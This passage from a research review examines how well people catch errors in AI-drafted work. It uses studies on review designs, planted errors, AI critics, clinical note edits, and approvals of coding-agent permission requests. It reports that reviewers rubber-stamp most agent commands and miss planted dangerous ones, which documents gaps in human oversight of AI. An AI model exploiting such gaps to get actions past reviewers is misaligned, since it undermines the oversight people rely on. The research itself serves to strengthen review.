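Some studies find strong automation bias and others find none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found it with four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with expert knowledge on work that was not part of their job. Three tested experts on realistic versions of their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

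Those groups add up to ten, and the list of nine citations includes one study twice, so the counts are approximate, though the pattern is clearer. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from people who had no reason to check the advice properly. If so, safety engineers may be less prone to it, because they review systems they know and may have to answer for the result.

The radiologists don't fit this explanation, because they were experts doing a familiar task and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. One difference may be that they had nothing definite to check against. A person who doubts an extracted number can look it up in the original study, but a radiologist who doubts a rating can only look at the image again and judge again. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is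 harder than establishing a current fact. A controllability rating is a prediction about how drivers will react, so an engineer without data from driving trials is in much the same position as the radiologist.

Money does not seem to be a good substitute for a professional stake, because it can make people try harder but cannot give them knowledge they lack. Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus, but Recchia and colleagues offered some of their freelancers $15 for each correct answer, and those freelancers still scored only 74% to 75%.

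Training may help, though the evidence is mixed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets, who had been taught about both AI and military decision-making, were less likely to follow the algorithm too readily. But they also differed from the public in other ways, and the researchers say they cannot prove the training was responsible. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent a large drop in accuracy, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the drop would have been larger without it.

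Knowing things the AI does not may help a reviewer more than training. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to be right. The gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest, rather than from skill at finding its mistakes.

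Safety engineers often have knowledge of this kind. They may know that the test track has a slope or that night staff at a plant routinely silence a certain alarm. They would probably catch errors that conflict with such facts more easily than errors about general engineering, where a model may be as accurate as they are. Recchia and colleagues expect the human advantage to shrink as models improve. It should shrink more slowly for facts about a particular site that nobody has written down.

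The frequency of errors also affects how well people watch for them. In these experiments, usually between a quarter and a little over half of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in a draft that contains only a few than participants caught in these experiments.

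A hazard table can combine both situations in the same row. The models in the SAFARI test named the persons at risk almost perfectly but got most integrity levels wrong. A reviewer who finds the first columns right in row after row may start to trust the ratings too, even though accuracy in one field is no evidence of accuracy in the other. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers do this.

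Studying rare errors also takes a lot of reviewing time. To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 92 errors. If 2.3% of fields are wrong, as in the pathology trial, reviewers would have to check about 4,000 fields, which would take 133 hours at two minutes each. An experiment could divide this work among 20 engineers, each reviewing 200 fields with four or five planted errors.

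## Experiments on review designs that raise or lower the catch rate

How a tool presents a draft can change how many errors people catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check fields that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. Their results imply that people caught about 81% of the wrong fields when the tool showed source passages, but only about 41% when it showed an AI's explanation. Those who saw explanations felt just as sure of their judgements and trusted the AI more, so reviewers' confidence in a tool is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

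Most review designs help people judge what is already in a draft, and few help them notice what is missing:

| Design | Errors it mainly targets | Effect on errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages beside each field | Wrong entries | At least as many caught as with the full source, in less time |
| AI explanations beside each field | Wrong entries | Fewer caught |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Both kinds | Good results in early tests, no clear gain in a recent trial |
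| Reasons and questions about assumptions | Both kinds | Unclear |
| Splitting the draft into smaller checks | Wrong entries | Promising, but a finished checklist can hide a gap |
| Sending only doubtful fields to a person | Wrong entries | Saves effort, but confident errors pass |
| Planted errors as a continuing audit | Both, if some plants are deletions | Measures the catch rate; effect on it untested |
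| A second person | Both, if they work separately | Depends on how far their errors overlap |
| An AI critic | Both kinds | Critics find many errors; the gain for reviewers is uncertain |

### Source passages and explanations

A reviewer can check a field quickly if the tool shows the passage it came from, and earlier research suggests that this saving in effort matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it.

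Irons and colleagues recruited 162 people online and gave each of them 15 fields to check, such as a study's location or its main finding. On average, 30% of the fields were wrong. Participants saw the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an AI's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
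| Correct fields rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The first two rows follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. They show that the three groups were about equally good at telling correct fields from incorrect ones, with sensitivities of roughly 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept a field, while the paragraphs made them more willing to object. In a draft with few errors, rejecting 16% of the correct fields could do more harm than good, so a reviewer should open the full source before changing a field that the paragraphs seem to contradict.

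The explanations may have done more harm than a real check would have. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A tool that asks a model to explain its own hazard ratings similarly prompts it to defend them.

Source passages have limits too. The type of evidence made no difference to accuracy on short facts, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with paragraphs, although that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs may be enough to check the speed in a driving situation but not a controllability rating that rests on several trials. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who used retrieved passages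 worked faster but missed more key information. A passage chosen to match an entry is unlikely to reveal a hazard that the document omits.

The catch rates may also be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence, and a hurried engineer might not open it at all.

Highlighting the supporting facts inside an answer has a similar weakness. In *HoT* (2025), people who saw highlights spent nearly 25% less time checking answers, but they recognized only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong, compared with 84% of the correct answers as correct.

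Experts have good reason to use citations, which makes misleading ones harder to resist. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found at least one supporting citation, compared with 66% of the others. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, perceived support raised the share who switched to the right answer from 34% to 77%. Apparent support for a wrong answer also led physicians to give up correct ones.

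Showing the case for another answer may reduce this problem. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read model-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. In an exploratory analysis, they did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, which was not a significant difference. For the braking row, a tool could show the best evidence for both C2 and C3 instead of only supporting the draft's rating.

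Experts may also need less explanation than other users. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people with more knowledge of the subject relied less on explanations of individual recommendations because they could judge from the raw data.

Some reports on evidence tools measure only satisfaction or time, not how many errors users miss. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which highlighted source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. The experts may have corrected errors faster or corrected fewer of them. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), users of an extraction tool preferred checking filled-in fields to starting from scratch, and one estimated that it would double their speed.

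### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down a rating before seeing the AI's can easily spot any disagreement and has a view of their own to defend. Early experiments supported this approach. *AI Watchdog* reports that making people commit to a judgement or withholding information from them reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in tasks with a single decision.

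A recent trial found no clear advantage in having clinicians give their own diagnoses before seeing an AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 US physicians on written cases. Those who gave their own diagnoses before seeing those of a customised GPT-4 scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect differences much below 10 points. Both groups did better than physicians using only conventional resources, who scored 75%.

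Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps in care than those who judged first. This is only weak evidence against judging first, because the AI scored 87% on its own and following it usually helped. The trial included no planted errors, so it measured average performance rather than how well physicians resisted bad advice. In the group that judged first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

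The trial also showed that the AI's diagnoses were not independent of the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them beforehand, compared with 3% when it worked first. A physician could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. Siddique's model allows for this kind of anchoring. A simple remedy is to have the AI finish its draft before it receives the person's, and then compare the two.

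People who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's answer can still abandon a correct one. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested five junior specialists who diagnosed cases before seeing an AI's suggestions, and they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion. The dermatology physicians, who also answered first, sometimes did the same.

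In the trial, physicians who judged first took only 57 seconds longer per case on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. But in a hazard analysis, writing every row before reading the draft would remove most of the time saved by using AI. An engineer could instead spend half an hour listing hazards before opening the draft, and rate the most serious hazards without seeing the AI's ratings. Listing hazards first is meant to catch omissions, which the medical trial did not test separately.

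### Reasons and questions about assumptions

Many tools let a reviewer accept a field with one click but ask for an explanation when the reviewer rejects it, which makes agreeing easier. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring extra work to reject a figure made crowd workers less willing to do so. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the imbalance, but it seems that no one has tested this directly with safety reviewers.

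In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they can continue. They had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no such questions.

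People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who reviewed the plans without questions. The abstract says that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is a stronger claim than the comparison with ordinary review supports.

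In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people in the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than people given no questions. But the analysis also reversed the raw results for the tasks, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumption questions.

Participants rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either one alone, but it did not measurably improve error detection. They found the questions about assumptions less mentally demanding than the combination. But Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were also the ones people found most frustrating.

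For the braking row, a useful question might be "What distance to the following car does C2 assume?" because it gives the reviewer something specific to check, whereas "Why do you agree?" is easy to answer with a stock phrase. Writing even a short reason for each of the brake study's 1,079 items would take about nine hours at 30 seconds per item. A team could require reasons only for high severity ratings, ratings that lead to QM and claims that a hazard does not apply.

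### Splitting a draft into smaller checks

A long entry can combine several claims, and a reviewer may accept all of them after checking one. Irons and colleagues found that people were less accurate on lists and summaries than on short facts, whichever evidence they had. *AI Watchdog* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check and steer an AI's data analysis better when the tool split the analysis into editable goals and assumptions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a legal tool that likewise divides a summary into small facts and compares each with its citations.

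In a hazard table, the sentence "Following drivers can brake in time because the brake lights come on immediately" contains a claim about the lights and a prediction about drivers. A reviewer could check the claim against the design and the prediction against driving trials. If the tool keeps both in one field, evidence about the lights may seem to support the prediction too.

Checklists can also create false reassurance. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested AI models on finding security flaws in computer code. In a preliminary test, a model examined 30 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. It classified both versions correctly in 10 pairs when it reasoned without extra information, but in only five or six when it received facts from a code-analysis program as a checklist. After working through the checklist, the model was more likely to classify a function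 as safe.

The test was small and involved no people, but the same could happen to an engineer who checks every row of a hazard table and then declares the analysis complete. Ghosh and colleagues' missing-step task is closer to what a safety team needs to test. Their experiment was not designed to compare kinds of error, so it does not show whether dividing a plan into steps makes an omitted step easier to notice.

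Small checks also lose context. A reviewer who sees one rating at a time cannot notice that two similar situations have different ratings. After checking the fields, someone still needs to compare related rows and look for anything missing.

### Confidence marks and selective routing

A tool can mark the fields where a model's confidence is low, so that a reviewer with little time checks those first. This works only if low confidence coincides with mistakes. *Automatic Detection of Data Entry Errors* (Lepoint, Mansur and colleagues, 2025) describes DocuBot, an Amazon tool that compares form entries with the contract they came from. It puts a check mark beside values that a model confirms, warns about apparent errors and sends inconclusive cases to a person. In a test on 50 old contracts, the model never gave an inconclusive answer. The researchers asked each question three times and recorded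 whether the answers agreed. Disagreement could be a more useful sign of uncertainty than the model's own statements.

Selective routing goes further and lets confident fields skip human review. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, tested this in a replay study presented at the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026. They took data fields from medical reviews, with known correct answers, and calculated what would have happened under different routing rules. The best rule used a separate confidence threshold for each type of field:

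| Route | Fields | Assumed human effort per field |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without review | 116 | 0 |
| Send to a person for checking | 154 | 0.25 if correct, 1.25 if wrong |
| Hide and have a person enter the value | 2 | 1 |

The routing rule needed 75.2% less effort than manual extraction and reached an overall accuracy of 98.2%. Effort was measured in units, with one unit being the work of entering a field by hand. Much of the saving in effort came from having an AI draft at all. Routing saved 33.2% compared with having a person check every AI-filled field.

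No reviewer took part in the replay, so the accuracy figure assumes that people corrected every error they saw. The 116 accepted fields were 95.7% accurate, and the only remaining errors were the five confident ones that passed unseen in those fields.

The published effort figures imply that 33 of the 272 AI values were wrong, 27 of them in fields sent for checking. If a reviewer caught 60% of those 27 and introduced no new errors, about 16 errors would remain and overall accuracy would be 94%. If the same reviewer checked every field, about 13 would remain. Most of the remaining errors would therefore come from imperfect review, but nobody would have had a chance to catch the five in fields accepted without checking.

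A person should check QM ratings even when the model is confident, because a dangerous hazard wrongly rated QM will have no safety requirement in the document to prompt a second look. Sampling the accepted fields would also help, but a random sample of 20 of the 116 would contain at least one of the five errors only about 62% of the time.

Routing can also change how people treat the fields that reach them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treated patients with breathing failure in written cases. The AI gave each of three possible causes a score from 0 to 100. For some clinicians, it withheld the scores likely to mislead them and said that it deferred to the clinician. The results for those causes were:

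| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores stopped the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the causes that still had scores. Missed treatments increased even though the clinicians had to confirm that they understood what deferral meant. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may explain some of the difference.

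The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so their router was better than a real one would be. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before showed little increase in missed treatments, but they were more likely to be physicians and tended to be older, so experience may not be the reason. If a tool filled in severity and exposure but left controllability blank, an engineer might similarly assume that the blank field mattered less. A clear instruction to make a new judgement, with the relevant evidence beside it, would probably be safer than an empty cell.

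### Planted errors as a continuing audit

A manager could check whether a reviewer is reading the drafts by regularly planting a few errors in them. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all five planted errors only about 1% of the time, so even a small audit can reveal someone who approves drafts without reading them. A team would need far more planted errors to measure improvement. Reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80% would take about 80 before the change and 80 after it.

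Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors and finds 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to notice, the draft contained about 20 real errors and eight remain. But if the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and only 40% of the real ones, finding 12 real errors would lead to an estimate of three remaining when there are actually 18.

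Planted errors need to resemble the mistakes that models make. Lepoint and colleagues altered values at random, for example by moving a date by one day or three years, but they were testing DocuBot rather than a human reviewer. Random changes are easy to produce, but some may be too obvious. Irons and colleagues asked a model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and then edited them to match the length and detail of the correct ones. A safety team could do the same with ratings and explanations, and delete some rows to test whether reviewers notice omissions.

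Both groups first confirmed that the original entries were correct, so they could score every answer. A team can do the same with finished analyses, but reviewers may recognise them. Planting errors in current work is more realistic but more dangerous, because a missed error could end up in the approved document. The tool would have to keep the planted errors in a separate copy, or remove them automatically before approval and restore any fields that depended on them.

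These experiments measured reviewers' performance once, using planted errors. They did not test whether regular audits of this kind keep reviewers alert, or whether reviewers start looking for planted errors and pay less attention to real ones. A team that adopts such audits should compare the results with errors that later turn up in tests or incidents.

### A second person

A second reviewer helps most when the two people tend to miss different errors. Lepoint and colleagues describe independent review as a typical control under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which governs corporate accounting. They add that reviewers are often scarce and entries can wait hours or days for one.

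Reviewers who read the same AI output are less independent than they appear. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test with a research paper submitted to a machine-learning conference. The four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people who read the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Their ratings may have been closer because the critique made them more accurate, or because it drew their attention to the same points. The test cannot show which, because it had only four people and no known correct rating.

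In a hazard analysis, a second person would probably add most by listing hazards before seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's corrections. For a disputed rating, the second person could see the evidence but not the existing ratings. Both arrangements take more work than adding another approval signature, so a small team might reserve them for the hazards with the worst possible outcomes.

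### AI critics

An AI critic reads a draft and points out possible errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with planted errors. The best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors, and all the models together found 83.3%. AI and human reviewers also tended to raise different issues, so a critic may notice things that a person would miss.

The AI systems wrote 61% of the comments in the comparison with human reviewers, and someone has to decide which comments are valid before any errors can be corrected. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some said that the AI had raised good points that human reviewers had missed. One accepted two critiques as reasonable but admitted having no expertise in the method they concerned. A safety engineer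 could likewise accept a critic's comment about human behaviour or software without the expertise to judge it.

Ease of use is not good evidence of a gain either. All four people who assessed the AI critique in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* found this easier than writing a full review. Three thought the critique improved their work and one thought it made their work worse, but the test did not measure how many errors they caught. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who thought a second AI had checked each answer caught far fewer errors, so an AI critic that mostly reassures people may be worse than having no critic.

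Models also accept reassurance too easily. Liu and Gao's main study, from October 2026, tested this with 11 model configurations and 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. The models received notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool. Some contained false assurances that a missing safety check existed, and others contained false warnings that an existing check was missing.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. A warning prompted a model to look for the check, which it usually found, whereas an assurance discouraged it from looking. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim directly, it refuted 79%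 of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could detect most of the false claims but often didn't check them unless asked.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve this. When the researchers presented assurances as claims to verify, the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new code, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, an increase that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not help. Having the model judge the code before seeing the notes, the equivalent of a reviewer judging first, also did little against false assurances.

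A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked each claim against the code, and a second judged the code after seeing which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised the detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Hiding the failed claims had helped less in an earlier comparison, so telling the critic that a claim is false seems useful. A second model, from Alibaba, improved from 78% to 84%, but this gain could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls.

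The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and they did not test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, safety documents contain many similar assurances, such as "the pressure monitor detects this fault" or "the driver can override the system". A critic should check these against the design and test records before it uses them to judge a hazard. Unlike the code in the experiment, those records may not show whether the claim is true. If they don't, the claim should go to an engineer marked as unverified.

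## Logs, interviews and failures from working use

Experiments with planted errors can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, but most participants know they are being tested. Records from ordinary work show how often people approve an AI's proposals and how much they change them. These records are easy to misread because they rarely show how many errors the proposals contained.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

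Some of the highest approval rates are for coding agents, AI systems that write software and ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites a figure of 93%. One participant clicked through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them.

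A careful reviewer would also approve most requests, though, because most commands are harmless. With p, c and f again standing for the share of items that are wrong, the catch rate and the share of correct items rejected, the approval rate is

1 − pc − (1 − p)f

If the reviewer rejects 2% of correct items, the formula gives:

| Share of items that are wrong | Approval rate if the reviewer catches every error | Approval rate if the reviewer catches none |
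|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 98.4% |

A high approval rate shows that a reviewer is missing errors only if errors are common. If they are rare, a perfect reviewer would approve almost as many items as one who approves everything. In the SAFARI test of automotive hazard ratings, 58.5% of the integrity levels based on GPT-5.5's direct answers were wrong, so a reviewer who approved 97% of them could have caught at most about 5% of the errors.

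A team can estimate how many errors a reviewer missed by rechecking some of the approved items. Suppose a reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 fields and rejects 30, of which 20 were wrong. A second expert rechecks 200 of the approved fields and finds eight errors. That suggests about 39 errors among all 970, so the first reviewer caught 20 of roughly 59, or 34%. The second expert will probably miss some errors too, so the true catch rate is probably lower. Neither count includes missing rows, which need a separate search.

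Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This makes rubber-stamping a more convincing explanation for the 97%, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users.

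Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in this test. The testers had rejected only six (5%) of the 116 commands the check missed, so having them review everything it let through would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

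Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Field-level review of a long hazard analysis could easily resemble a stream of permission requests, which is another reason to require separate approval only for the most important fields.

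People who review one kind of output carefully can also approve another without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because they used agents more. The figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher or lower. A safety engineer who edits the hazard table thoroughly may likewise approve, without close review, the requirements that a model derives from it.

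### What clinicians change

Clinicians seem to change AI drafts much more often than developers reject commands. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used AI to draft notes from their conversations with patients. In the 960 drafts with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged.

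The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. The most common problem was omission, found in 18% of drafts. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Physicians recognised no error in about two-thirds of the drafts, but they left only 15% unedited. That is reassuring, but Taylor and colleagues did not link the edits to the ratings, so it doesn't show that physicians edited the drafts that contained errors. If errors were as common in the 143 unedited drafts as in the full set, about 46 of those drafts contained an error, and about eight of those errors were serious.

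The amount of editing is also a poor guide to the number of errors. All 26 rated drafts in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) received a perfect score, yet physicians changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 otolaryngology drafts with editing data. These may not have been the same drafts, but much of the editing probably reflected preference. Removing a false diagnosis might change only one or two words.

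A log is more useful when it records what kind of content changed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to AI-drafted notes at the University of California, Irvine. Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%, while only 7.2% concerned language style. One typical edit replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. Another changed "due to" to "likely due to", so the note no longer stated the cause as certain.

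These clinicians clearly did more than polish the prose. But Guo and colleagues sampled only edited notes, so the study cannot show how often clinicians approved a draft without reading it or what they missed in the drafts they edited.

A dashboard that counted every opened draft as accepted would greatly overstate how much clinicians relied on the AI. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who started from the AI's draft 58% of the time but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 replies (25% of the total). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern across real-world pilots, where clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly all drafts needed edits.

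Time records can help show whether reviewers checked a draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies by Tai-Seale and colleagues, in which access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading but did not change the time they spent replying. Physicians often kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. An approval after ten seconds would therefore look suspicious, although a long delay might only mean that the physician was interrupted.

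Clinicians took part in the conversation that the note describes, so a physician can remember that the patient never mentioned diabetes. An engineer reviewing a C3 rating has usually not watched the drivers behind try to brake. High edit rates in clinics are therefore weak evidence that engineers would make edits as often.

Comparable figures for drug safety are hard to find. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* explains that reviewers in this field check whether a report is complete, look for duplicates and decide which reports are urgent. *Trust but Verify* describes earlier AI tools at the US Food and Drug Administration that gained limited acceptance among safety reviewers, even though the tools seemed to perform adequately. The reviewers were sceptical about using AI to judge whether a drug had caused an event. They were more interested in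 a tool that found duplicate reports, because they could easily check whether two reports described the same case.

An override rate for causality judgements would be hard to interpret because experts disagree with one another. In one of the agency's studies, three experts sorted reports by how likely it was that the drug had caused the event. Even after the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, all three agreed on only 61% of the reports. A reviewer who overrides the AI may therefore be correcting an error or taking a position that another expert would reject. To tell these apart, the log would have to record the reviewer's reason and, for a sample of cases, a second opinion.

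### A finished notebook with a hidden flaw

Logs of approvals and edits do not show what people were thinking. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company to think aloud while they used a coding agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, and to present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation.

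The task's data did not record which employees had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving. The agent usually built this stand-in from facts about employees, such as their work patterns, and then used the same facts to predict it. The prediction was circular, so it could be more than 90% accurate without showing anything about who would leave.

Fifteen of the 20 participants built a model. Eleven of those models had the circular flaw, and none of the participants who built them, four of whom had relevant expertise, noticed it. The instructions given to all participants included a warning that the data did not record departures.

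Participants who delegated the implementation to the agent completed an average of 68% of the required items, compared with 27% for those who steered it themselves. Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence is weaker. Validity scores averaged 52% for those who delegated and 62% for those who steered. A similar gap between participants who understood their own work well and those who did not was not statistically significant.

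The effect on understanding was clearer. Participants who led more of the work themselves, rather than leaving it to the agent, could better explain what they had built (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Two designers completed every required item but could not answer any of the questions about how their models worked. A safety engineer in the same position could sign a complete hazard table without being able to defend any of its ratings.

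Two of the participants who completed every item asked the agent to check its own work. One asked whether the notebook met all the requirements, and the other had agents criticise each other, but neither participant found the flaw. The model that Ma and colleagues used to help grade the notebooks also missed it sometimes, and the human graders had to correct its scores. An AI critic may therefore overlook the same flaw as the AI that wrote the draft, even when a person with the right expertise could find it.

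Close reading was not enough to find problems either. One designer kept reading the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues", and a time log would have counted this as careful review.

Participants also reviewed a separate flawed notebook without AI. About 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain tool. None noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. The first error was visible in the text, but to find the second, participants had to compare the text with a number elsewhere. A hazard table would have the same kind of error if a reason described braking failures as "frequent" next to a test result of one failure in a million hours.

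The study was small and took place at one company, and most of the notebooks would probably have improved with more time. Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Still, the findings show how a professional can take part in every step and approve a result that is fundamentally wrong.

### Stated trust and observed checking

Participants who trusted AI more at the start of that study were much more confident in their finished notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. They also found the work more engaging and satisfying. If a company had asked them how well the tool was working, the people most willing to delegate would have given favorable answers.

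People's accounts of their own involvement were also unreliable. Before the task, participants rated how much control they usually kept when working with an agent, and two researchers later rated how much control the participants kept during the task. Among the 12 participants with less expertise, seven kept less control than they had said and none kept more. The experts' ratings were close to the researchers' on average. The task may have been unlike their usual work, but a safety manager should still be wary of relying on reviewers' own accounts of whether they check everything.

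A similar gap appeared in a study of software architecture documents, which describe a system's parts and the reasons for its design. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) built a tool that drafts these documents from a company's existing diagrams, component catalogue and other files. Thirteen architects and engineers each used it for about 30 minutes and then gave an interview.

Eleven of the 13 said they would not accept a document that no person had reviewed, but nine accepted the draft largely as it was during the session. Nine also found or suspected at least one error. In one case, the tool had described the wrong component entirely. At least five people must therefore have largely accepted a draft in which they had found or suspected an error, though they may have corrected it. Several blamed the short session or their unfamiliarity with the system.

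The four people who noticed no errors lacked both knowledge of the system and time to review the draft. Klatt and colleagues point out that time pressure makes the tool attractive but can also keep people from doing the review needed to trust its output. One participant said the draft took minutes to produce but would take at least a day to read, understand and correct. If a manager schedules only enough time to produce the draft, the time is saved by cutting the review.

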